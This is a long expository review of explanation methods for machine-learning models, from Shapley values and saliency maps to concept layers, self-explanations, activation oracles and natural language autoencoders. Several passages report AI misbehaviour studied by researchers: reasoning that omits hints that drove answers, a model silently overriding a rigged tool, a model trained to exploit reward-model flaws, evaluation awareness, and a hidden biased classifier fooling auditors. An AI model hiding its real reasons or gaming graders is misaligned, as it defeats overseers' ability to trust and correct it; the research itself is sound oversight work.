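Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among players. Here the players are the inputs. They join one at a time, in every possible order, and each input's score is the average amount by which it raises the output when it joins:

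φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × (f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S))

S runs over all groups of the other inputs, p is the number of inputs, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their real values. The number of groups doubles with every extra input and passes a billion at 30 words, so programs use only a sample of them. The most popular program, SHAP, usually replaces the missing inputs with values from a set of background examples.

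### The same scores for AND and OR

The threshold unit can compute AND or OR, depending on one parameter, yet its inputs can get the same Shapley values either way. For the input (1, 1), both functions output 1. If 0 stands for a missing input, the output of an AND unit rises from 0 to 1 when the second input is added, while that of an OR unit rises when the first is added. Each input comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its average contribution is 1/2 in both units. Someone who sees only the Shapley values can't tell whether the output required both inputs or just one.

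Other methods give different answers. Computing a gradient requires a smooth function, so the table uses x₁x₂ for AND and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ for OR, which match the two units whenever the inputs are 0 or 1.

| Method, at input (1, 1) | Score of each input for AND | Score of each input for OR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Drop in output when that input alone becomes 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 1/2 | 1/2 |
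| Shapley values, all-zero baseline | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley values, averaged over all four combinations as baselines | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| LIME without a penalty, all four combinations weighted equally | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| LIME without a penalty, weight halved for each changed input | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The gradient separates AND from OR, but for OR it gives both inputs a score of 0, as if neither contributed to the output. LIME's scores depend on how quickly its weights fall off, which the user chooses. All these numbers are correct, but they measure different things, such as what would happen without an input or how the inputs should share the credit, and people tend to call either one "importance".

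*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna and colleagues, 2022) found that popular explanation methods often disagreed about the same prediction from a real model, and that practitioners tended to resolve these disagreements with ad hoc rules of thumb.

### Maps that barely depend on the learned parameters

If a score explains something a network has learned, destroying what the network learned should change the score. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers, using pictures of the scores called saliency maps. They replaced the parameters of a trained network, Inception v3, with random numbers in 17 steps, from the last layer to the first, and redrew the maps as they went. They also trained smaller networks on images with shuffled labels, which left no real link between image and label for a map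 to show. These networks memorised the labels of over 95% of their training images but could only guess on new ones.

Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every parameter was random. With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost as soon as the last layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird stayed visible as many more layers were randomized. The formula multiplies by the input, so the input's shape appears in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

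Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image tool that uses no trained model. People found them convincing partly because they would have looked at an object's edges themselves. These maps were plausible but not faithful, and Adebayo and colleagues warn against judging a map by eye.

Guided backpropagation's failure on the random-parameter test was less general than it seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the images. When an image contained several objects and only one of them determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its map for a random network looked clearly different. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed, so this result is no reason to prefer one to the other. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map that depends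 on the parameters may still misrepresent what they do.

### Hiding a biased rule

LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs, many of which are unrealistic. Changing a defendant's record at random might produce an 18-year-old with 30 previous convictions. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this by training a detector to distinguish real records from altered ones. Their classifier applied a racially biased rule to records the detector classified as real and a harmless rule to the rest. Real people therefore got decisions from the biased rule, while LIME and SHAP mostly tested the harmless rule and gave high scores to harmless features.

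One of their datasets was COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants in Florida. *SHLIME* (2025), a later attempt to make the two methods harder to fool, reprints the COMPAS results for comparison. These results show how often each feature had one of the three highest scores.

Such an attack needs a dishonest developer, for instance one who expects an auditor to use LIME. But the scores can also be unreliable when the developer is honest. Training only pushes a model to give sensible outputs for inputs like those in its data, so its output for the 18-year-old with 30 convictions may be arbitrary, and LIME and SHAP will use that output to compute their scores.

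### A limit that no baseline removes

In the AND and OR example, a different choice of baseline was enough to make the Shapley values differ. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in general no choice is enough. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline.
- Linearity: if a model simply adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

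Shapley values and integrated gradients have both, and people often cite these properties as reasons to trust them.

Even when a model has only one input, that input's score may not show whether increasing it would raise or lower the output. Suppose two bank models set an applicant's chance of approval from income alone. Both give a 20% chance to an applicant with no income and a 60% chance to Ana, who earns €40,000. With zero income as the baseline, completeness requires income's score to equal the difference, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, in both models. In the first model, the chance rises steadily with income and keeps rising past €40,000. In the second, it peaks at 80% for an income of €30,000 and is falling at €40,000. Earning a little more would therefore raise Ana's chance in the first model and lower it in the second.

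The theorem makes this general. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two claims about how a model behaves near a given input, such as "raising this feature helps" and "raising this feature hurts". Specificity is the chance of keeping the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of choosing the second when that one is true. Taking the worst case over all models that fit each claim,

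specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A perfect test would reach 2, and a coin toss that ignores the model reaches exactly 1.

The proof requires that the feature can vary somewhat around its current value and that the baseline extends beyond that range. It also requires a family of models flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way farther away. Neural networks of moderate size easily meet this requirement. The theorem is stated for continuous inputs, but Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof also works for discrete inputs that can take more than a few values.

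The theorem concerns the worst case, so it leaves open whether the scores are this misleading for the networks people actually train. The researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. Then they checked whether the scores could predict the direction of the change and whether the output would change much. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

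The theorem does not apply in a few cases. Most methods describe a linear model correctly, because it behaves the same way near the input as everywhere else. Gradients reliably predict the effect of a sufficiently small change, because that is what they measure. A user can also always skip the scores, change the input and run the model again. By the researchers' formula, if the output never changes faster than the input, five random trials are enough for a 92% chance of detecting that a 5% change in one feature can move the output by 1%. Ten features that vary together, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, require roughly 20,000 trials.

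Repeated runs can take a lot of computation, but their results are straightforward to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a study of cancer trials in which researchers took a Shapley value near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule made no difference to patients' survival. The theorem shows that the value alone cannot support this conclusion.

### Scoring the input of a text generator

Most of these experiments used models that output a single label. Sun notes that researchers have recently adapted the methods to models that write longer answers, but the scores are harder to compute and interpret for text. Each new token depends on the prompt and all of the answer so far, so a 200-token answer to a 500-token prompt has about 120,000 scores. Gradients are also harder to interpret because they describe the effect of a small change to a word's vector, and the changed vector usually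 doesn't correspond to another word.

Removing words causes problems too, because the remaining sentence may be ungrammatical or mean something else, and an ordinary language model isn't trained to treat a gap as missing information. It is also unclear which output to measure. Deleting "please" from a request could make the exact wording of the original answer much less likely, even if the new answer tells the user the same thing.

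Many of the relations that matter in text are between words. In the fact-checking example about the Rodney King riots, Sun points out that scoring each word separately can't show that "Rodney" in the claim supports the verdict because it matches "Rodney" in the evidence. Newer methods help by scoring pairs of words or phrases, but they produce many more scores to read.

A further problem is that even perfect scores for the words in a question cannot show how two models' parameters differ. Suppose one model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra" and another answers "Sydney". Both answers depend heavily on "capital" and "Australia", so both explanations may highlight those words even though the models have different parameters.

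### Models built to be explained

Because of problems like these, Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should use models people can read from the start. She reasons that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would make the original model unnecessary. A simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. She also argues that readable models are often just as accurate when the data are tables of meaningful variables. One of her examples is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts rearrest about as well as the proprietary COMPAS system.

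In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about explanations of large language models. They argue that a separate explanation of an opaque model is either unfaithful or not known to be faithful, since a model with a fully faithful explanation would no longer be opaque. This is partly true by definition, and it does not rule out finding a faithful explanation after training. Researchers did so for one trained network when they found that the formula for addition on a circle describes it faithfully and readably. An explanation can also correctly answer a narrow question, such as what happens when a word is missing, without reproducing the whole model.

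Rudin's proposal is harder to apply to language because nobody knows how to write a short, readable program that holds a conversation, whereas three rules can predict rearrest. The most ambitious attempt to build a language model along these lines is Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model. The paper's last author, Julius Adebayo, also led the 2018 tests with random parameters.

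Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful score. "Agreement" requires the score to predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the model. "Validity" requires the intervention to be of a kind that occurred in training. Gradients fail on agreement when the change is large. LIME and SHAP fail on validity when they feed the model inputs unlike any in its training data, which also made the attack by Slack and colleagues possible.

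Guide Labs changed the training task to meet the validity condition. Its diffusion model, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in words after a random share of them has been replaced with a special mask token. Because training included many positions that contain no information, replacing a word with the mask is a fair way to test what would happen without it.

The system then scores words by integrated gradients with the mask as baseline, which loses some of this advantage. In training, each position held either a word or the mask, but integrated gradients averages gradients over blends of the two. It is also doubtful that the scores match the effect of masking a word. In the AND and OR example, integrated gradients gave each input 1/2, while removing one input lowered the output by 1 for AND and by 0 for OR. Madsen and colleagues track four measures of interpretability, but all four concern the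 concept layer, and none tests whether the word scores predict the effect of masking a word.

### The concept layer

The larger innovation is a layer between the transformer and the final multiplication that scores the possible next tokens. It rewrites the transformer's output vector as a sum of three parts: 33,732 labelled concepts such as "academic and commercial publishing", about three times as many unlabelled ones that the model develops for itself, and a remainder that neither set reproduces. Each concept has its own direction and an activation between 0 and 1. Because the last step is linear, the score of any token y splits exactly:

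score(y) = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

Suppose the token "verdict" has a score of 6.0, of which a concept for criminal trials contributes 2.0. Switching that concept off at this point lowers the score to exactly 4.0, so the explanation matches this step perfectly, without any estimation. But this is the last step in the network, and billions of opaque parameters have already determined which concepts are active. A concept for Australian cities could be fully active in a model that says "Sydney". Madsen and colleagues explicitly promise answers to particular questions about an output, and do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

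Their main claim is that the concept layer reduces performance only slightly, and that the reduction doesn't grow with scale. They trained conventional and diffusion models, with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer shifted the scaling curves by what they call a small, fixed amount, and all four measures of interpretability improved with more computing power.

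The small models are weak evidence for the first finding. The concept list stays the same size at every scale, so the layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B. The paper acknowledges that this handicaps the smallest models and makes the larger ones appear to improve faster. However, a curve fitted to the small models predicted Steerling-8B's error fairly well (2.61, against a measured 2.72). Testing the layer's effect on performance directly would require an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same text without the layer, but the paper compares the finished model only with other developers' models.

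| Model | Base version, average of seven tests | Instruction-trained version, average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling-8B as within about 10% of the average for the other models, whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That is roughly true of the base version, which is 11% below the average, but the instruction-trained version, the kind people talk to, is 26% below. The other models are also small and came out between 2023 and early 2025. The comparison makes it plausible that a readable layer can be added with little loss of performance, but it provides little evidence about how much performance frontier models would lose.

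### What passes through the unlabelled part

The paper's measure, concept contribution, is 0.876 for the base model, but this does not show how much of an output the labelled concepts explain. The measure counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together and compares them with the remainder alone, so a model whose labelled concepts did nothing could get the same figure. It also adds up the sizes of contributions and ignores their signs. If the labelled concepts contributed +5 to a token's score, the unlabelled ones −5 and the remainder +1, the net score would come entirely from the remainder, but the measure would still be 0.91.

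When Madsen and colleagues left out the remainder in a smaller trial, the model lost enough ability that they decided to keep it. The unlabelled concepts can only be named after training, which brings back the difficulties of explaining a finished network.

Labelled concepts can also encode information that their labels don't mention, as in the paper's example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The layer would correctly report how much "sports" contributed, but the reader would draw the wrong conclusion. To limit such overlap, Guide Labs penalises statistical dependence between the labelled and unlabelled parts. The penalty (lower is better) was 1.5 for the base model and rose to 2.9 after instruction training.

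Software chose most of Steerling-8B's concepts. A language model from the company Mistral tagged 44 million passages of text, and a clustering program sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 groups. The Mistral model then classified the groups by coherence and named the coherent ones, and further rounds merged near-duplicates. About 38% of the concepts fall under science because the training text contained so much of it. Only eight labels concern alignment, the area where a safety auditor would probably want the most detail. The vocabulary of Steerling-8B's explanations therefore comes largely from another network whose parameters nobody can read.

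Guide Labs checked the names with people. Nine annotators looked at lists of words associated with 100 of the concepts and found a recognisable idea in 55% of their responses. For 34 concepts, annotators then rated possible names without knowing who had written them. They gave the machine-written names an average of 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people 3.50. The study is small but sensibly designed. It shows that the names suit the words, but it doesn't show whether they describe what the trained model does with each concept. To test that, the paper used a language model to compare each name with the tokens that the concept promotes, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5.

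Editing the concepts gives better evidence that the model uses them. The researchers steered the model towards 72 randomly chosen concepts while it wrote, and scored the text from 0 to 2 for both the presence of the concept and the quality of the writing. After training meant to improve this kind of control, the combined score was 1.15. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on an earlier version of the model. So the concepts influence the output, although prompting seems to work about as well.

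All of these results come from Guide Labs, whose own team wrote the paper. The company has a commercial interest in the results because it offers Steerling-8B through a product called Clarity. It has also released the base and instruction-trained models, so outsiders can run the most informative experiment, which is to switch off the unlabelled concepts and the remainder and see how much the model can still do with only the named concepts.

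## Can a generative model explain its own answers?

Scoring the input and adding a concept layer both require extra technical work. A user can instead ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, and it will give reasons in plain English. Researchers call this text a self-explanation. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks even more like a record of how they reached the answer.

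### Sarkar's objection

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model generates an explanation of its answer the same way it generated the answer, by predicting one token after another. A real explanation of how the model produced the answer would have to draw on the activations, parameters or training data behind it. If the model has no access to these while it writes, its explanation cannot reflect them, whether the user asks for reasons along with the answer or afterwards. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they seem to describe.

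A model's explanations of its own answers can mislead people who treat them as evidence. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was in the usual legal databases.

In a transformer, attention heads use activations from earlier positions in the text, including the positions where the model worked out its answer. A model that explains an answer later in the same conversation therefore has access to some of the relevant activations, so an accurate explanation is possible in principle. But ordinary training never checks explanations against those activations, so only experiments can show whether an explanation is accurate.

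An explanation can be based on the model's actual behaviour and still be inaccurate. Sarkar's examples of properly grounded explanations include LIME and SHAP, but both gave misleading explanations of a racially biased classifier.

### Reasons that leave out a cause

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave early evidence that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, and their accuracy fell. Another cue, in which the user suggested a wrong answer, lowered accuracy further, by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cue. Both models are now obsolete, but later researchers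 kept the design. They plant a cue, check whether it changes the answer, and then look for it in the explanation.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied this to models trained to reason in writing. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

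There is still more reason to treat written reasoning as an explanation than reasons composed afterwards, because the model takes it as input while producing the answer. In a long calculation, the final figure may really depend on the intermediate results in the text. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) calls this dependence causal faithfulness and distinguishes it from explanatory faithfulness, or whether the text reveals what drove the decision. Reasoning can have one without the other. For example, a model's answer might depend on the steps it wrote, while an unmentioned hint determined those steps.

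### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A self-explanation can also describe the wrong procedure. In 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

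When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Nothing in training required the model's description of addition to match the way it adds. The researchers think it learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, but had to learn to do addition by whatever means made its predictions accurate.

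The schoolbook account does not describe how the model adds, but it predicts the model's answers very well. Anyone who believes it will expect 98 for 41 + 57, and will nearly always be right about similar sums. Even a mistake might not reveal which method the model used. If the correct answer is 95, forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85, but the two-route method would also give 85 if its estimate came out a little under 90.

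### A test based on prediction

Tests that plant hints become less informative as models improve, because newer models are misled by the hints less often and researchers have few cases to study. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the prediction test, which measures whether an explanation helps an observer guess how the model will answer related questions.

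In their experiment, a model reads a description of a patient, answers whether the patient has heart disease, and explains the answer. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess what the first will answer about a similar patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers took both patients from real medical records and let them differ in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. They measure the benefit of the explanation as a share of the possible improvement:

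gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30%. An explanation that misleads more often than it helps gives a negative gain.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions, using five predictors. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. By subject, gains ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Larger Qwen 3 models gave more useful explanations, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

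No explanation could have achieved a gain of 100%, because some models answer the same question differently on different runs. The researchers estimated that a predictor given the most likely answer to every question would have gained 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The explanations produced gains of 35.6% and 34.9%, less than half of those estimates.

A helpful explanation might just state sensible medical criteria that most models apply, without drawing on any special access to the process that produced the answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

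| Family of the model being predicted | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, models' own explanations improved predictions more than explanations written by other models, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other models, which had no access to the explained model's activations, still wrote explanations that produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the explanations' value for prediction therefore doesn't depend on a model's access to its own internals.

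The remaining advantage is real but hard to interpret. Some of it may come from written reasoning that the model produced and the outsider did not see. The Gemma 3 models, which write no such reasoning, had the smallest advantage, but it was still measurable. Even this smaller advantage doesn't require a model to read its own activations, because the same parameters produce both the answer and the explanation. A model in which age weighs heavily on the diagnosis may also be more likely to write about age.

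### When the explanation misleads every predictor

Mayne and colleagues also measured how often all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. The rate was about 15% for the smallest Qwen 3 model and 6% to 9% for the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models they list. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, but the first explanation had not mentioned sex. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

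The wider pattern doesn't support reading this as a model hiding a bias. In predictions of people's income, explanations were more likely to mislead when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly fail to put complicated criteria into words. However, their questions gave the models no clear incentive to misreport, and they say nobody knows whether the results carry over to situations with such an incentive. They also tested only choices between two options, and extending the method to free text remains an unsolved problem.

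*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) raises more general doubts about tests of faithfulness. A language model may give a different answer, or the same answer with different reasons, each time it runs. Removing a comma or asking the model to explain itself can also change its answer. A model may also ignore its input, which is a problem for tests that delete the words an explanation cites. Some models still label a text as positive or negative after researchers delete every word that expresses a feeling.

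These objections apply most strongly to deletion tests. Mayne and colleagues avoid damaged text by using real records, and their estimate of the best possible gain shows roughly how much is lost to inconsistency. If deleting the words an explanation cites leaves the answer unchanged, that counts against the explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. But the choice of test does matter. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) ranked models' explanations by two published measures of faithfulness and found that the two can produce substantially different rankings.

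Even with better data, a test based only on answers can't distinguish between methods that produce the same answers. The Clock and Pizza networks, for example, compute the same remainders by different methods, so someone who predicts every remainder correctly still doesn't know which method a network uses.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest using self-explanations as arguments for people to weigh. For example, a model might set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. This is sensible because the doctor can check the arguments against the patient's test results, regardless of how the model produced them. But it does not help an investigator who wants to know why the model preferred one diagnosis. Herrewijnen and colleagues also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so the problem of measuring faithfulness remains.

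### Training a model to name what influenced it

If ordinary training never checks explanations, a developer could add a check. Cheah and colleagues did this with two models of about 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. In one example, they ask a model why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and it might answer "to be helpful". They then insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and the model might now answer "to take credit". A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if the answer changes and leave it out if the answer stays the same.

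The model earned a reward of 1 when its explanation followed this rule and 0 otherwise. This penalizes a model that mentions every inserted word as well as one that mentions none. The researchers measured the correlation across a dataset between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. The correlation rose from near zero to as high as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on question sets not used in training. If the cases were balanced and the errors split evenly, a correlation of 0.664 would mean that explanations followed the rule about 83% of the time.

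A model's explanations can omit information about a decision even when that information is available to the model. The researchers separately trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular insertion had changed their decision. The models became good at this, with correlations above 0.66, but their explanations still rarely mentioned the insertions they could identify correctly.

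It is less clear that the successful training taught the models to base their explanations on what had produced their answers. They may have learned which kinds of inserted words tend to change answers, which would earn the same reward. A general ability to report causes ought to carry over from one kind of cause to another. Cheah and colleagues tested this with phrases that push the model towards an answer the user prefers. Llama showed some transfer from random words to these phrases but none in the other direction, and Qwen3 showed none in either. The researchers say they can't yet explain the difference.

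### Translating activations into English

Written reasoning is also becoming a poorer source of explanation, because newer models do more of the work without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

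Activation oracles instead let a researcher ask questions about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) build one from a copy of the model under study, adjusted with thin added matrices like those used for Centaur. The oracle's prompt contains a question and placeholder tokens, where the program inserts the activations. The oracle then generates an answer in English.

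To train an oracle, researchers need activations paired with questions whose answers they already know. In one dataset, a user tells a chatbot to include a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply, then asks an innocuous question. The researchers record activations from the conversation and train the oracle to report that the chatbot is presenting paradoxes about quantum mechanics. Researchers also commonly train oracles to reproduce the text just before the position an activation came from.

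Training methods have since become more elaborate. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses an oracle that receives activations from every layer of the other model, each inserted at the oracle's corresponding layer. The oracle trained on about 288,000 examples. Three eighths concerned the user, three eighths asked for the surrounding text, and the rest asked what the other model would write next.

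Researchers can test an oracle on cases with known answers, but the interesting cases are those where nobody knows the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model's activations indicate that the model is under evaluation or in deployment. It poses the question with the options in both orders and averages the results, because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift the scores of oracles they had trained by 10% in either direction.

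Oracles also answer when they should not. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) quotes an oracle's developers as warning that it often answers "even when confidence is low". It also cites a finding that about half of free-text answers were too generic to check. One remedy is to sample several answers and keep an answer only if most samples agree on it. This removes random inventions but not mistakes that the oracle makes every time.

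An oracle's failure to mention a concept is not conclusive either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes between a concept being present in an activation and an oracle being able to put it into words. If an oracle doesn't mention deception, for example, the activation may still contain some trace of it.

### Descriptions without a question

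The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed need no question and no answer key. Training rewards the two copies of the model for making small the difference between an activation h and the version ĥ rebuilt from its description:

‖h − ĥ‖²

The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The two copies could in principle achieve this with a private code, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers now begin by training the first copy to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the original passages. To check for codes hidden in readable text, they also paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the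 words.

Starting from summaries makes the descriptions confident and readable before the first copy has learned much about activations, so their fluency is not evidence that they are accurate.

Some of the checks show that a description was more than plausible and picked out something the model uses. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the next, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and mostly used "mouse" or "house" instead. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

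The 36 + 59 case contrasts with one in which a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a software tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that result. They gave the researchers a hypothesis about a mechanism that the model's own output had left out. The researchers tested it with a different method, an attribution graph, which supported the hypothesis.

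The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test, in which an AI agent had to discover the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model. Training had taught the model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, which led to odd habits such as putting chocolate in recipes. Without access to the training data, agents with the descriptions found the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for agents with only other tools.

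### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. One description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that did not include it. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the reconstructions improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

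They did find some rules of thumb for telling true claims from false ones. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

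All these rules come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about what the model was doing internally usually can't be checked this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked them by changing conditions that ought to affect the model's descriptions. The descriptions referred less often to being tested when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and more often when they strengthened an internal direction associated with testing.

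These results support comparisons between conditions but not exact rates. Anthropic found descriptions indicating awareness of being tested in 26% of transcripts from a standard programming benchmark and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. It counted a transcript if even one of 50 sampled tokens had such a description, so a different sample size would have given a different percentage. In a test that gave the model an incentive to commit blackmail, the descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model's own writing did. Even for tokens right beside an explicit statement that the scenario might be a test, the descriptions left out that possibility.

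Oracles also give made-up answers, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find harder to recognise because an oracle can build a story around what the question mentions. When asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, one of their oracles confidently gave a rationale about memorable brand names. They trained it with a simple method, so better oracles may make fewer such errors. Even so, an unprompted description that mentions Russian is stronger evidence than a "yes" to the question "Does the model represent the user as Russian?"

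An autoencoder also generates hundreds of tokens to describe each activation, and Anthropic says the computation this takes makes it impractical to describe every token of a long transcript. In December 2026 Lindsey still judged tools of this general kind too unreliable to be a main line of defence. In its own investigations, Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the descriptions rather than relying on single claims.

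## Is there one correct explanation of a trained network, and could anyone find it?

Invented details are a fault of the tool, and better training may reduce them. Other limits could remain even with perfect tools, because they come from the problem itself. Several explanations may fit a network equally well, and finding the best one may take too long to be practical. A short explanation may also fail to describe a complicated system exactly.

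### Two routes to the same answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is A OR B, so it always equals X. A researcher looks for a circuit by choosing some parts to keep, setting the others to 0 and checking whether the output stays the same.

| Parts kept | Reproduces the normal output | Also right when someone sets A or B by hand |
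|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No |
| A | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| A and B | Yes | Yes |

An explanation is identifiable when it is the only one that the evidence and the criteria allow. Here, three explanations pass the ordinary test. Preferring small circuits narrows them to two, A by itself and B by itself. No rule about simplicity can choose between these, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

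More experiments show which circuit is correct. If the researcher forces A to 0 while X is 1, the network outputs 1 because of B, but the A-only circuit predicts 0. If the researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the B-only circuit predicts 0. Only the circuit with both parts predicts the output correctly every time, and the preference for small circuits had ruled it out.

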